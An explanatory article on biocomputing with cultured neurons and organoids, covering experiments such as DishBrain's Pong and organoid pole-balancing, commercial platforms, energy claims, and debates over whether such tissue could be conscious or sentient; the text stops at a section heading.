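# Organoid intelligence, biocomputing and the risk of creating sentience

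## Living neurons as computers, and the question they raise

A biocomputer processes information using living neurons connected to electronics. Researchers grow the neurons in a laboratory, usually from human stem cells, and keep them on a chip that can stimulate them and record their electrical activity. Some devices use a flat layer of cells, while others use neural organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of nerve tissue with some features of a developing brain region. Organoid intelligence is the research programme that aims to compute with organoids. The research is at an early stage, though companies already sell machines that run on cultured neurons and rent out remote access to them.

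Biocomputing is attractive partly because brains use little energy. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) compares a whole adult human brain, which uses roughly 20 watts, with the Frontier supercomputer, which uses 24.6 megawatts and has raw processing power in the same range by some estimates. However, nobody has built a biocomputer remotely like a whole adult brain.

Neurons are also the cells with which people feel pain, and this has led scientists and philosophers to ask whether a biocomputer could feel anything. Researchers with the same evidence disagree about whether organoids or machines are more likely to be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, is more worried about consciousness arising by accident in organoids than in any new large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026)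 recounts that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. Organoids do poorly on theories like Dehaene's. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, reviewed the main scientific theories of consciousness and found only one that present organoids might satisfy, and thought even that one doubtful.

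The dispute is over which systems to watch and what would be a reason to stop building them. People can disagree about this without believing that existing biocomputers feel anything. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) reports a broad scientific consensus that current organoids are not capable of sentience, even in a rudimentary form. But the Council expects that organoids could one day become complex enough to be serious candidates for sentience.

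### From stem cells to nerve tissue

Most neural organoids begin as pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any type of cell. Some of these come from embryos that couples donated after fertility treatment. Others are made from adult skin, hair or blood cells, which laboratories reprogram into a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. More rarely, researchers start from fetal brain tissue donated after a termination. The neurons carry the donor's genes in every case.

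Researchers can then grow the stem cells into either a flat culture or an organoid. To make a flat culture, they spread the cells in a single layer and add chemical factors that push them towards becoming particular kinds of neuron. The neurons then connect to their neighbours across the surface of the dish or chip. To make an organoid, researchers let the cells clump together and grow the clump in a supporting gel or floating free in nutrient fluid. The cells multiply, specialise and arrange themselves into structures, some of which resemble early brain anatomy. The 2013 experiment that gave neural organoids their name produced regions that looked like parts of the cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and retina.

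*A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) defines an organoid as a laboratory-grown system that organises itself, includes several cell types and has some of the architecture and function of an organ or part of one. Mature neurons packed into a ball are not an organoid if they barely rearrange themselves, because self-organisation matters more than shape.

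The same consensus sorts neural organoids by how much the researcher steers their development. A regionalised organoid develops under chemical signals that guide it towards one part of the nervous system, such as the cerebral cortex or the spinal cord. An unguided organoid develops without these signals into a mixture of cells from different regions, often including some non-neural cells. Researchers make an assembloid by fusing organoids with one another or with other specialised cells. One assembloid joins cortical tissue to spinal and muscle tissue, and stimulating the cortical part makes the muscle twitch. Another links four parts into a version of the pathway that carries touch and pain signals towards the cortex.

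All of these remain far simpler than a brain. Organoids grow to only a few millimetres across, about 4 mm at most, because they have no working blood vessels and their cells depend on what soaks in from the surrounding fluid. As an organoid thickens, the fluid stops reaching the middle, and the cells there often die. Organoids also usually lack microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosik attributes both absences to the embryonic layer the tissue comes from, which produces neurons but not blood vessels or microglia. Chiaradia and Lancaster (2026) write that most neural organoids still fail to capture the diversity of cells in the nervous system.

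The developmental age of organoids is hard to state. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says the cells of most organoids resemble those of a fetus a few months after conception, but Kosik considers it highly problematic to assign a piece of tissue to a stage of brain development, and Paşca and colleagues decline to endorse the term "fetal-like". An organoid can contain cells of a certain maturity without being anything like the brain those cells would normally belong to.

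Researchers are working on all of these limits. They add blood-vessel cells and microglia to make more complex assembloids, and they try to pump nutrients through the tissue with tiny fluid channels. They have also transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where the tissue matured further and connected to the host's brain and blood supply. The limits that make today's organoids look safe may therefore not apply to those grown later.

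### A scale of neuron numbers

Size is the easiest property to compare, and it often comes up in arguments about sentience. The figures below are approximate, and those for cultures and organoids include cells of all types.

| System | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Flat neural culture | tens of thousands to about a million cells |
| Neural organoid | 100,000 to several million cells |
| Fruit fly brain | 140,000 neurons |
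| Honeybee brain | just under 1 million neurons |
| Mouse brain | 70 million neurons |
| Human brain | 86 billion neurons |

The range for organoids combines two estimates. Talavera and Ulmann put current organoids at up to about 100,000 cells, while the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a lentil-sized ball of several million. Differences in diameter could explain much of the gap, since a ball three times as wide has twenty-seven times the volume. The animal figures are standard anatomical counts. A flat culture has no natural size, because the experimenter decides how many cells to put on the chip.

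A large organoid has about as many neurons as an insect and far fewer than a mouse, but neuron count is a poor guide to what it can do. A honeybee uses its million neurons to fly, find flowers and remember the way home. An organoid with as many cells has no eyes or wings, and its neurons have never had to work together to keep an animal alive. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, and their arrangement probably matters at least as much as the number of neurons.

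### How a culture becomes part of a computer

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical discharges that pass from cell to cell. Because spikes are electrical, engineers can stimulate neurons and record their activity with an electrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes. The cells sit on top of the array, or around it in newer three-dimensional designs.

An array by itself lets a researcher send pulses in and read spikes out. A closed loop adds consequences: the neurons' activity changes a real or simulated environment, and the change comes back to them as stimulation. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points*, of view, describe an example from Alysson Muotri's laboratory, in largely unpublished work, that linked an organoid to a spider-shaped robot. A loop of that kind runs through five steps:

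1. Encode. The robot's sensors register that a wall is close, and a computer turns the reading into a pattern of electrical pulses.
2. Stimulate. The electrodes deliver the pulses to the tissue.
3. Record. The electrodes pick up the spikes that follow.
4. Decode. A program converts the spikes into a command. It might, for instance, turn the robot left when one group of electrodes registers more activity than another.
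5. Feed back. The robot moves, its distance from the wall changes, and the new reading starts the next round.

The loop may run for hours, and researchers hope the tissue will change its activity over that time. It is easy to overestimate the neurons' role, because ordinary software encodes the input and decodes the output under rules that people wrote. When a robot approaches a wall, the cells receive only electrical pulses, and Kosik points out that electrode stimulation is the only input an organoid can receive from the outside world. Talavera and Ulmann add that the readout is still coarse and that no general method exists for getting information reliably in and out. If the robot steers away from the wall, an observer has to work out how much of the steering came from the tissue and how much from the program around it.

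### Consciousness, sentience and valence

Behaviour of this sort also leaves open whether the system is conscious. A system is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* takes it as a baseline, on which it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. Intelligence, by contrast, concerns what a system can do. A program might play chess very well with no experience at all, and a newborn baby may have vivid experiences while being able to do very little.

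Valence is the good or bad quality of an experience, negative for pain and positive for pleasure. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics defines it similarly, in terms of feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. In principle, a system could be conscious without being sentient, for example if it experienced only a uniform grey field that felt neither good nor bad.

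Some biocomputing papers use "sentient" in a second sense, for any system that responds to sensory signals, which would include a thermostat. The title of a 2022 paper, for example, attributes sentience to neurons playing the video game Pong. Seth avoids the word because of this confusion, and Paşca and colleagues ask researchers to describe what the cells do instead of implying that organoids are learning or sentient. Here, sentience means the capacity for good or bad experience unless otherwise noted.

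Sentience matters morally because what happens to a sentient being can be good or bad for that being. If a procedure hurts it, that is a reason against the procedure, even when no owner or bystander minds. The reason may be weak, and other considerations may outweigh it, but it does not depend on the being's intelligence or species. Some philosophers go further and hold that any conscious being has moral status, whether or not its experiences have valence, which would include the creature in the grey field.

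People recognise suffering in animals largely by behaviour such as flinching, crying out or nursing a wound. An organoid can do none of these things, so if one ever did suffer, the people looking after it might not know.

### Two views of what consciousness needs

Biological naturalism, a name introduced by the philosopher John Searle, is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that ordinary computers lack. In Seth's version, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are, and life need not be carbon-based. The relevant properties may include metabolism and the way cells constantly rebuild themselves. This view explains why suspicion of consciousness falls on neurons in a dish, which are alive, rather than on a data centre. Still, a biological naturalist can consistently believe that no organoid so far has had any experience.

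Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. "Computation" here normally means manipulating symbols step by step according to rules, as digital computers do. Several scientific theories fit this view but disagree about which computations count. According to global workspace theory, which Dehaene defends, a conscious system makes selected information available to many of its parts at once. According to higher-order theories, a conscious system must represent its own mental states. On such accounts, either a silicon computer or an organoid would be conscious if it performed the right computations. A functionalist who rates today's organoids as low-risk does so because such small networks do so little, and would have to reassess the risk if they did more.

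These are not the only views. Integrated information theory, the possible exception in Kosik's survey, ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure and gives no special role to life or computation. Seth also describes a mixed position, in which consciousness is a matter of computation but only living systems can carry out the necessary computations. Someone who held this position could deny that the chatbot is conscious, as a biological naturalist does, but would still have to ask, as a functionalist would, what the cells in the dish are computing.

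## What computers made of living neurons have done

Cultured neurons have played a crude game of Pong, balanced a virtual pole, searched a small grid for food and helped a computer tell Braille letters apart. In each case software encoded and decoded the signals, so a good score is little evidence of what the neurons contributed unless researchers have checked how well the electronics would have scored without them. They have checked this much more carefully in some experiments than in others.

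### Pong

Researchers have connected neuronal cultures to simulated worlds for more than two decades. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes how one culture steered a simulated animal and another learned to keep a simulated aircraft level. The best-known system of this kind is DishBrain, which played Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), using the disputed term "sentience" to mean only responsiveness.

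The team spread about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million human cells grown from stem cells, over an array of some 26,000 electrodes that could record from 1,024 of them at once. Eight electrodes sent the ball's position in the game to the cells as electrical pulses. Which of the eight was active depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it reached the paddle's side. The software counted spikes in two sets of "motor" regions every 10 milliseconds and moved the paddle up if one set produced more spikes and down if the other did.

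When the paddle met the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the usual voltage, followed by a four-second pause. The ball then set off again in a random direction. The design came from the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory holds for a dish of neurons, the cells should gradually shift towards activity that prevents the random pulses. The theory doesn't require those pulses to feel bad, though it is reasonable to ask whether they could.

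Across 399 sessions of 20 minutes each, both mouse and human cultures averaged more hits per rally in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The average didn't rise for the controls, which were arrays that held only nutrient fluid, live cultures that moved the paddle without any signal about the ball, and a paddle controlled by random noise. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture also averaged more hits per rally than every control.

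The improvement was unlikely to be luck (t = 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones), but the play was still poor. Kagan and colleagues defined a long rally as more than three hits in a row, and by the end the human cultures did not have significantly more of these than the fluid-only arrays. The human cultures had also started worse than fluid or noise, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start.

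A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the neurons were responding to the consequences of their activity. Some cultures received the usual signals after hits and misses, some received silence after a miss, and some received no feedback at all, with the ball bouncing on. Only the cultures that received the usual signals improved over a session. They didn't reliably keep their gains and appeared to start again each time.

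The cells had to do a fair amount of the work in DishBrain, because its decoder had no machine-learning component, only a correction that evened out regions with different levels of background activity. But the team's pilot work shows how easily electronics can produce what looks like learning. In one pilot, the method for screening out stimulation pulses failed, so some pulses may have been counted as spikes. The team then changed the software to ignore all motor readings during stimulation. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues also cite later work in which a hydrogel, an inanimate wet polymer, improved at Pong when connected to the game. A rising Pong score is therefore not enough to establish that neurons have learned. The evidence for learning in DishBrain depends on its controls, which included electrically inactive kidney cells that showed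 no improvement on the same hardware.

### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz (*Cell Reports*, 2026) gave organoids grown from mouse stem cells a harder control problem. The organoids had to keep a hinged pole from falling over on a virtual cart by pushing the cart left or right. Small errors grow quickly in this task, so a controller can't succeed by staying still and occasionally getting lucky, as a Pong paddle can.

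The team first recorded spontaneous activity to find individual neurons, then pulsed each one 50 times to see which others fired in response. They used this map to pick two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with a strong direct connection. With the pole upright, each input received about 1.1 pulses a second. At a tilt of 16 degrees, where the attempt ended, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. The software smoothed the firing of the two outputs over time and used the difference between them to set the force on the cart, up to 10 newtons in either direction.

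Training used a different set of neurons. They received a 300-millisecond burst of pulses only after the pole had fallen, and only if the average time over the last five attempts was below the average over the last 20. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm (a program that learns by trial and error from scores) decided which neurons to pulse. It kept a value V for each candidate and updated it after every attempt:

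V ← V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E

Here R is the number of seconds the pole stayed up, and E is high for recently pulsed neurons and then fades. Suppose a neuron has a value of 20, has just received its first pulse (E = 1), and the next attempt lasts 30 seconds. Its value rises to 23, and the algorithm becomes somewhat more likely to choose it again.

Training ran in cycles of about 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. The team called a cycle proficient if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold taken from the top 1% of a random controller's performances. *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* (ScienceAlert) gives the published share of proficient cycles as 2.3% with no training pulses, 4.4% with pulses to random neurons and 46% with continuous adaptive training. The data Robbins (2025) deposited under the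 paper's title cover 19 organoids and 432 cycles.

*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) compares the 46% rate with the rate for random training, but the two numbers come from different kinds of experiment. The random cycles alternated with other conditions in the same organoid, while the 46% comes from runs that used adaptive training throughout. When adaptive training also alternated with other conditions, the rate was 22.8%, according to the 2024 preprint. That is still about five times the rate for random training, and I think it is the fairer comparison.

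Before training began, the experimenters also chose different input and output neurons for any organoid that never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in its first cycle. The strength of the direct connections they measured accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance between experiments. Much of the success therefore came from finding tissue with suitable wiring. Wiring alone was rarely enough, since organoids almost never reached proficiency in cycles without training pulses.

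The algorithm kept track of which pulses had helped and chose the next ones. The organoid carried the signal from tilt to push, and the pulses changed its responses. After the 45-minute rest, its performance fell back to baseline. David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, expects lasting improvement to require more complex organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. He also told the university that replacing computers with brain tissue isn't the team's goal and would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids.

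### Finding food in a grid

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, worked with the Honda Research Institute Europe on a study that left more of the learning to the cells. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had flat cultures of human neurons steer an agent around a six-by-six grid in search of food. At each step, the culture received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Its activity then selected a left turn, a step forward or a right turn. The correct move always matched the signal, so a lookup table with three entries would solve the task.

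The encoder turned the signal into a pulse rate. With a minimum of 4 pulses a second and a maximum of 40, for example, "left" became 4, "ahead" became 22 and "right" became 40. In the later experiments, all the stimulating electrodes sat in the middle of the array and pulsed at the same rate as each other. Three regions at the edge, equally far from the middle, stood for the three moves, so the layout did not favour the correct one. To do well, a culture had to start responding to different pulse rates with activity in different regions. After each move, it received regular bursts if the move had helped and random pulses if it hadn't.

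Nobody knew which pulse rates, strengths and timings would work, so the team used an optimisation program to test 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. The program narrowed these to 64 and then to 12 that produced consistent improvement over the baselines. That is fewer than 1% of the combinations, which suggests that a culture's failure at a task may be due as much to a bad interface as to incapable cells.

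The encoder, decoder and feedback rules stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to happen in the culture. The team measured how often the chosen move was correct, with chance at 33%. For the best 1% of configurations, the rates over five short episodes were 39%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 53%. Arrays without cells stayed near 10%. When the team scrambled which region stood for which move in the recordings from the best runs, the upward trend disappeared.

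These controls make the navigation study the strongest evidence so far that the neurons themselves adapted to a task, but the effect is modest. Nearly all the gain came in the last episode. Selecting the best performers afterwards also favours lucky runs, and the gain is smaller in larger groups of top performers, with the best 10% going from 35% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues did find that learning reappeared when they applied the chosen settings to different cultures, which is evidence against luck as the explanation.

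The paper's main comparison is with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning program. With the same 150 steps of experience, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in one long episode and 1.25 times as high in five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. The cultures therefore had an advantage in learning from little experience, but the test was very short and the DQN was tiny, with a hidden layer of eight units. Given up to 1,000 episodes, the DQN settled at about 75% of the maximum score.

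The cultures are also slow. With the best settings, 150 steps take 15 to 30 minutes, including feedback, while an ordinary computer can simulate several times as many in seconds. Learning from few examples would matter more for a physical robot, which has to learn in real time, but nobody has shown that the cultures keep this advantage in a task as complicated as controlling one.

### Recognising Braille

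In other experiments, the tissue doesn't have to learn the task. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* distinguishes decoders that map spike counts directly to an action from decoders that use machine learning to interpret the spikes. With a machine-learning decoder, the software can do the learning, and the tissue only has to respond differently to different inputs.

In reservoir computing, engineers feed a signal into a complicated system, the reservoir, which scatters it into many different responses. They then train a simple program to read the answer from those responses. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues used an organoid as the reservoir, and it helped classify snippets of speech and predict a chaotic mathematical series. The organoid's performance improved over time, so the tissue may have done more than scatter the signal.

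In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) used a similar division of labour at the University of Bristol. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over raised Braille letters, making 1,300 recordings of the 26 letters at five depths. Software condensed each recording into pulses for eight electrodes, varying features such as the number, strength and timing of the pulses. The team sent these to human forebrain organoids and counted the spikes at each electrode over the next half second. A support vector machine, a long-established type of classifier, then predicted the letter from the eight counts.

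The classifier identified the letters correctly 61% of the time using the responses of one organoid and 83% of the time when it combined the responses of three. Random guessing would score about 4%. But the set-up was open loop, meaning the organoids received no feedback, so the classifier learned the letters rather than the organoids.

The organoid can't have added any information about the letter either, because everything it received was already in the pulses. But it could rearrange that information into a form that is easier to classify or that survives noise better. The most relevant test is therefore to run the classifier directly on the pulses, with no tissue in between. Liu and colleagues found that classification was more robust to added noise with three organoids together than with this direct method. This is some evidence that the tissue helps, but not that an organoid recognises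 Braille, and part of the benefit may come simply from combining three responses.

### When stimulation wears the response down

All of these systems depend on stimulating the same tissue repeatedly, which can change it in ways unrelated to the task. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) gave two organoids ten pulses on each of five days within a week. A third organoid of the same age received its first pulses on day 7 and responded across about 93% of the array that day, while the two organoids stimulated over five sessions responded across about 10%.

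The previously stimulated organoids could still respond to the first pulse of the day with a strong burst, but their later responses collapsed. Nadimi and colleagues also found that the tissue fired almost all at once, with no measurable spread outwards from the electrodes, which is hard to reconcile with a signal passing through successive stages of processing.

Three organoids, only one of them a control, are too few to show how common this is. The pulses were also much stronger than in the other experiments, at a nominal 100 microamps, compared with 2.5 in the best settings of the navigation study. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons, because an organoid that responds differently after a week of training may have learned something or may have worn down. Only a control with the same history of stimulation can distinguish the two. Wearing down is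 also a practical problem for anyone who wants to sell computing time on living tissue.

### Machines to buy or rent

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a unit that holds one culture on one electrode array. The unit can serve as a small incubator and has a pump that can replace the nutrient fluid, although staff changed the fluid by hand every day for many of the cultures in the navigation study. Users can run experiments on CL1 units remotely through the company's Cortical Cloud service. The navigation study used this service, and a central server sent settings to many units in parallel.

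Some reports put the number of neurons in a CL1 at about 200,000, and others at about 800,000. The lower figure matches the company's laboratory protocol. Zhou and colleagues put 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on each mixed-culture chip, and only the 100,000 cortical neurons on each cortical-only chip. The higher figure matches the number of mouse cells on each DishBrain array in 2022, so it may come from that older system. Both are starting counts, and some cells will have died by the time an experiment runs.

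The company has also shown a CL1 playing Doom, a first-person shooter. Software may handle most of what makes the game look far more demanding than Pong or a six-by-six grid. A chip with 60 electrodes can't deliver anything close to the full picture on the screen, so a program has to reduce the scene to a few signals before stimulating the culture, then turn a few spike counts into moving, turning and shooting. The more of the game this program handles, the less the neurons have to do. Runs without cells and runs with a scrambled decoder, like those in the navigation study, can show what the neurons contribute.

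Cortical Labs has linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, and a rack in Singapore holds 20. At 200,000 neurons each, 15 units would contain 3 million neurons, about as many as three honeybees have. The neurons live in separate dishes, though, and can influence those in another dish only through electronics. Whether linked cultures would be one subject or many, if they were subjects at all, depends on the theory of consciousness.

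The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to organoids, rather than flat cultures, through its Neuroplatform, which the Bristol team used. The system has four arrays with four organoids on each, and every organoid sits on eight electrodes. The organoids are about half a millimetre across and can stay electrically active for up to about 100 days. Customers write Python code to stimulate them and record the spikes, so a researcher can experiment on living human neural tissue without having a laboratory or knowing how to grow cells.

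### The energy argument

The main commercial argument for biocomputing is that the brain uses little power. Liu and colleagues' version of the argument accounts for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the spiking of neurons in silicon. These chips can run on thousandths of a watt, but they are projected to use kilowatts or megawatts if scaled up to the complexity of a human cortex. If cultured tissue kept the efficiency of a 20-watt brain as it grew, a large biocomputer could use far less energy than a comparable machine.

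Existing devices don't have this efficiency. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median power draw of 22.7 watts. A unit with 200,000 neurons uses slightly more power than a human brain with 86 billion, or nearly half a million times as much per neuron. If cultured neurons need about as much energy as neurons in a brain, the whole culture uses around 50 millionths of a watt, and almost all of the unit's power goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive.

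Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1's 22.7 watts with the roughly 600 watts of a workstation with a graphics processor. The comparison favours the CL1 only if the two do similar work, and they don't. The DQN in the navigation study was small enough to run on a very cheap, low-power chip. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, two of whom work at Cortical Labs, repeat the case for biological efficiency in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), but acknowledge that neuromorphic hardware is currently more scalable and robust than living tissue.

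A larger device could plausibly use less energy per neuron, because its electronics and life support would serve many more neurons. But larger tissue would also need more electrodes and a better way to deliver nutrients, and nobody knows how much more energy these would use as the tissue grew. A useful benchmark would measure all the energy a culture and a chip each use to perform the same task to the same standard. Zhou and colleagues write that fair benchmarks will have to wait until researchers can measure how much computation living neurons do.

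## The biological case for worrying about neurons rather than chips

A CL1 and a small computer program have both learned to steer an agent towards food in the same simulated grid. A biological naturalist would say that the CL1's neurons might feel something while they do this, but would rule this out for the program. John Searle, who named the view, argued in his BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984) that the behaviour of the brain's parts causes mental processes, which take place in the structure those parts make up.

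Biological naturalism now covers several positions. Seth ties consciousness to life itself, while others think that some physical feature of nervous systems matters and that a machine might one day have this feature without being alive. A dish of neurons may therefore meet the requirements of one version of biological naturalism but not another.

### Staying alive, prediction and the missing software

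Seth argues that brains lack the separation of software from hardware that engineers build into computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels in which some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful by-products of their own metabolism, whereas a computational theory treats those spikes only as signals. Neurons also use nitric oxide as a messenger, which passes freely through cell membranes instead of following the connections between neurons. A silicon substitute would have to detect it in an unworkable number of places.

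These details count against a well-known argument for conscious machines, developed by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person behaves as before. It would be strange if their experience faded while they went on talking normally, so silicon seems able to support consciousness. Seth replies that no silicon part could do exactly what a neuron does, so the replacement could never happen as described. His reply removes a reason for believing computational functionalism but, as he acknowledges, doesn't refute the view.

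Seth's positive case concerns what brains are for. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they fail, and what a person experiences is the brain's current best guess. Some guesses are about the outside world. Others are about the state of the body and serve mainly to control it. For example, blood pressure has to rise when a person stands up, or the person faints. In his view, emotions are what it feels like when a brain monitors and regulates the body that keeps it alive. He thinks this explains why emotions and moods feel good or bad, while vision mostly presents objects in space.

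This drive to stay alive continues down into single cells. A cell makes its own components and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make the factory, and a computer doesn't make itself either. To connect the cell with the brain, Seth uses the free energy principle, the same theory from which the DishBrain team derived its feedback. The central quantity, free energy (F), is never smaller than the surprise of a sensory signal s:

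F ≥ −ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability the system's internal model assigns to the signal. A signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. A system that keeps F low therefore keeps its surprise low. Over the long run, average surprise equals entropy, a measure of the disorder that a living thing must resist to stay alive. Under standard assumptions, reducing F also amounts to reducing prediction errors. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception in some physical sense minimise the same thing, though he notes that researchers still debate what this equivalence means.

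If he is right, programming a computer to imitate the process would not be enough to make it conscious. A simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a computation, which is disputed.

The free energy principle is the most contested part of this argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of the biological view but thinks his ambitious use of prediction is probably a mistake. A LessWrong forum post, *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, objects that the principle is general enough to apply to many materials, so anyone who accepts it should think conscious language models more likely. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly argues that most of the properties Seth explores may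 not be unique to living systems. Seth could give up the principle and still hold that regulating the body explains why experiences feel good or bad. But it would then be harder to extend that explanation to every cell, and so to a culture, which has cells but no body.

### Rhythms across cell membranes

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who works on animal minds, reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he also rejects the neuron-replacement argument, arguing that two systems are only ever functionally similar to some degree. A silicon part that responds a millisecond late functions slightly differently from the neuron it replaced. As the surgeons replace more neurons, such differences add up, both inside the brain and in the person's behaviour. Some of them may matter to consciousness, and the thought experiment can't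 show which.

Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is a kind of electrical activity. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) distinguishes the spikes that pass from neuron to neuron from slower rhythms that extend across large parts of the brain. Engineers can reproduce a network of spikes in a computer fairly easily. The rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect, come from charged particles moving back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells. They influence when neurons spike, and the spikes also influence them.

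The rhythms change when people fall asleep, go under anaesthesia or start to concentrate, but many neuroscientists regard them as a by-product of more important activity. Godfrey-Smith's answer draws on experiments by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates, so that a fly's brain activity revealed which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the team made the small one more attractive by switching on a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronised with its flicker. A similar rhythm accompanies attention in humans, yet a fly has no cortex and fewer neurons than a CL1.

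That is good evidence that the rhythm accompanies attention, but weaker evidence that it has any effect, because the team manipulated the reward and not the rhythm. Godfrey-Smith also mentions research in which people did better on memory tasks when a scalp device made a slow rhythm more synchronised. This is closer to a causal test, though it concerns memory and not experience. Simple rhythms occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious, including Hydra, which has a few thousand neurons at most. Ned Block, another philosopher sympathetic to the biological view, has asked why flickering electric lights, which might affect brain rhythms all day, have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

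Godfrey-Smith also has a more speculative reason to connect rhythms with experience. At any moment, a person's experience combines what they are attending to with their mood, tiredness, background sounds and the feel of their body. A rhythm across the whole brain, which many inputs can alter at once, has a similar structure. A computer can calculate how such a rhythm would behave, but no charged particles flow back and forth across membranes inside it. Godfrey-Smith thinks new hardware might have real rhythms of this kind without being fully alive, and on this point he disagrees with Seth.

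He calls organoids "a different matter" from present AI. He thinks that organoids, and hybrids of neural and artificial parts with enough neural tissue, may raise practical problems "quite soon". But his account also requires a point of view, which animals get from sensing, acting and linking the two through processing. Language models have neither the rhythms nor the point of view. A robot with good senses comes closer to having a point of view, and an isolated organoid may have some of the rhythms.

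### What carries out the computation

Block's "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2026) distinguishes a computation from the physical processes that carry it out, without committing to rhythms or metabolism as the processes that matter for consciousness. For instance, one neuron inhibits another by making it less likely to fire. In a brain, this usually happens when a chemical crosses a tiny gap between the cells. In an artificial neural network, a negative number has the same effect. Computational functionalists assume that only the effect matters for consciousness, but Block thinks the chemistry might matter too. Studying humans and other animals can't settle the question, because they always have both the computation and the chemistry.

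One candidate is the alternation in nervous systems between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. A blog post on Block's paper, *Does consciousness require biology?*, reports that he considers whether chemical signalling is special because it allows inhibition, but admits that purely electrical connections can inhibit too. He also considers learning, which does depend on chemical connections in animal brains. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the alternation is simply a good way to build a nervous system that is fast and can rewire itself. That would explain why animals have it, but not why it would produce conscious experience.

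The blog's author objects that nobody has identified a mechanism by which the chemistry would produce experience. The objection also applies to the other proposals, and Block accepts that the biological view needs a breakthrough. He argues that functionalists have too quickly dismissed an alternative that may be true, but he doesn't claim to have shown that chips can't be conscious.

In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block drew another distinction, which matters more for biocomputers, between experience itself and the availability of information for reasoning, decisions and reports. He thinks some simple organisms may have experience with very little information available for these uses, and some machines may have the information available without any experience. If so, neither a culture's poor play at Pong nor a chatbot's fluency is much evidence about whether it feels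 anything.

### Which systems have the proposed properties

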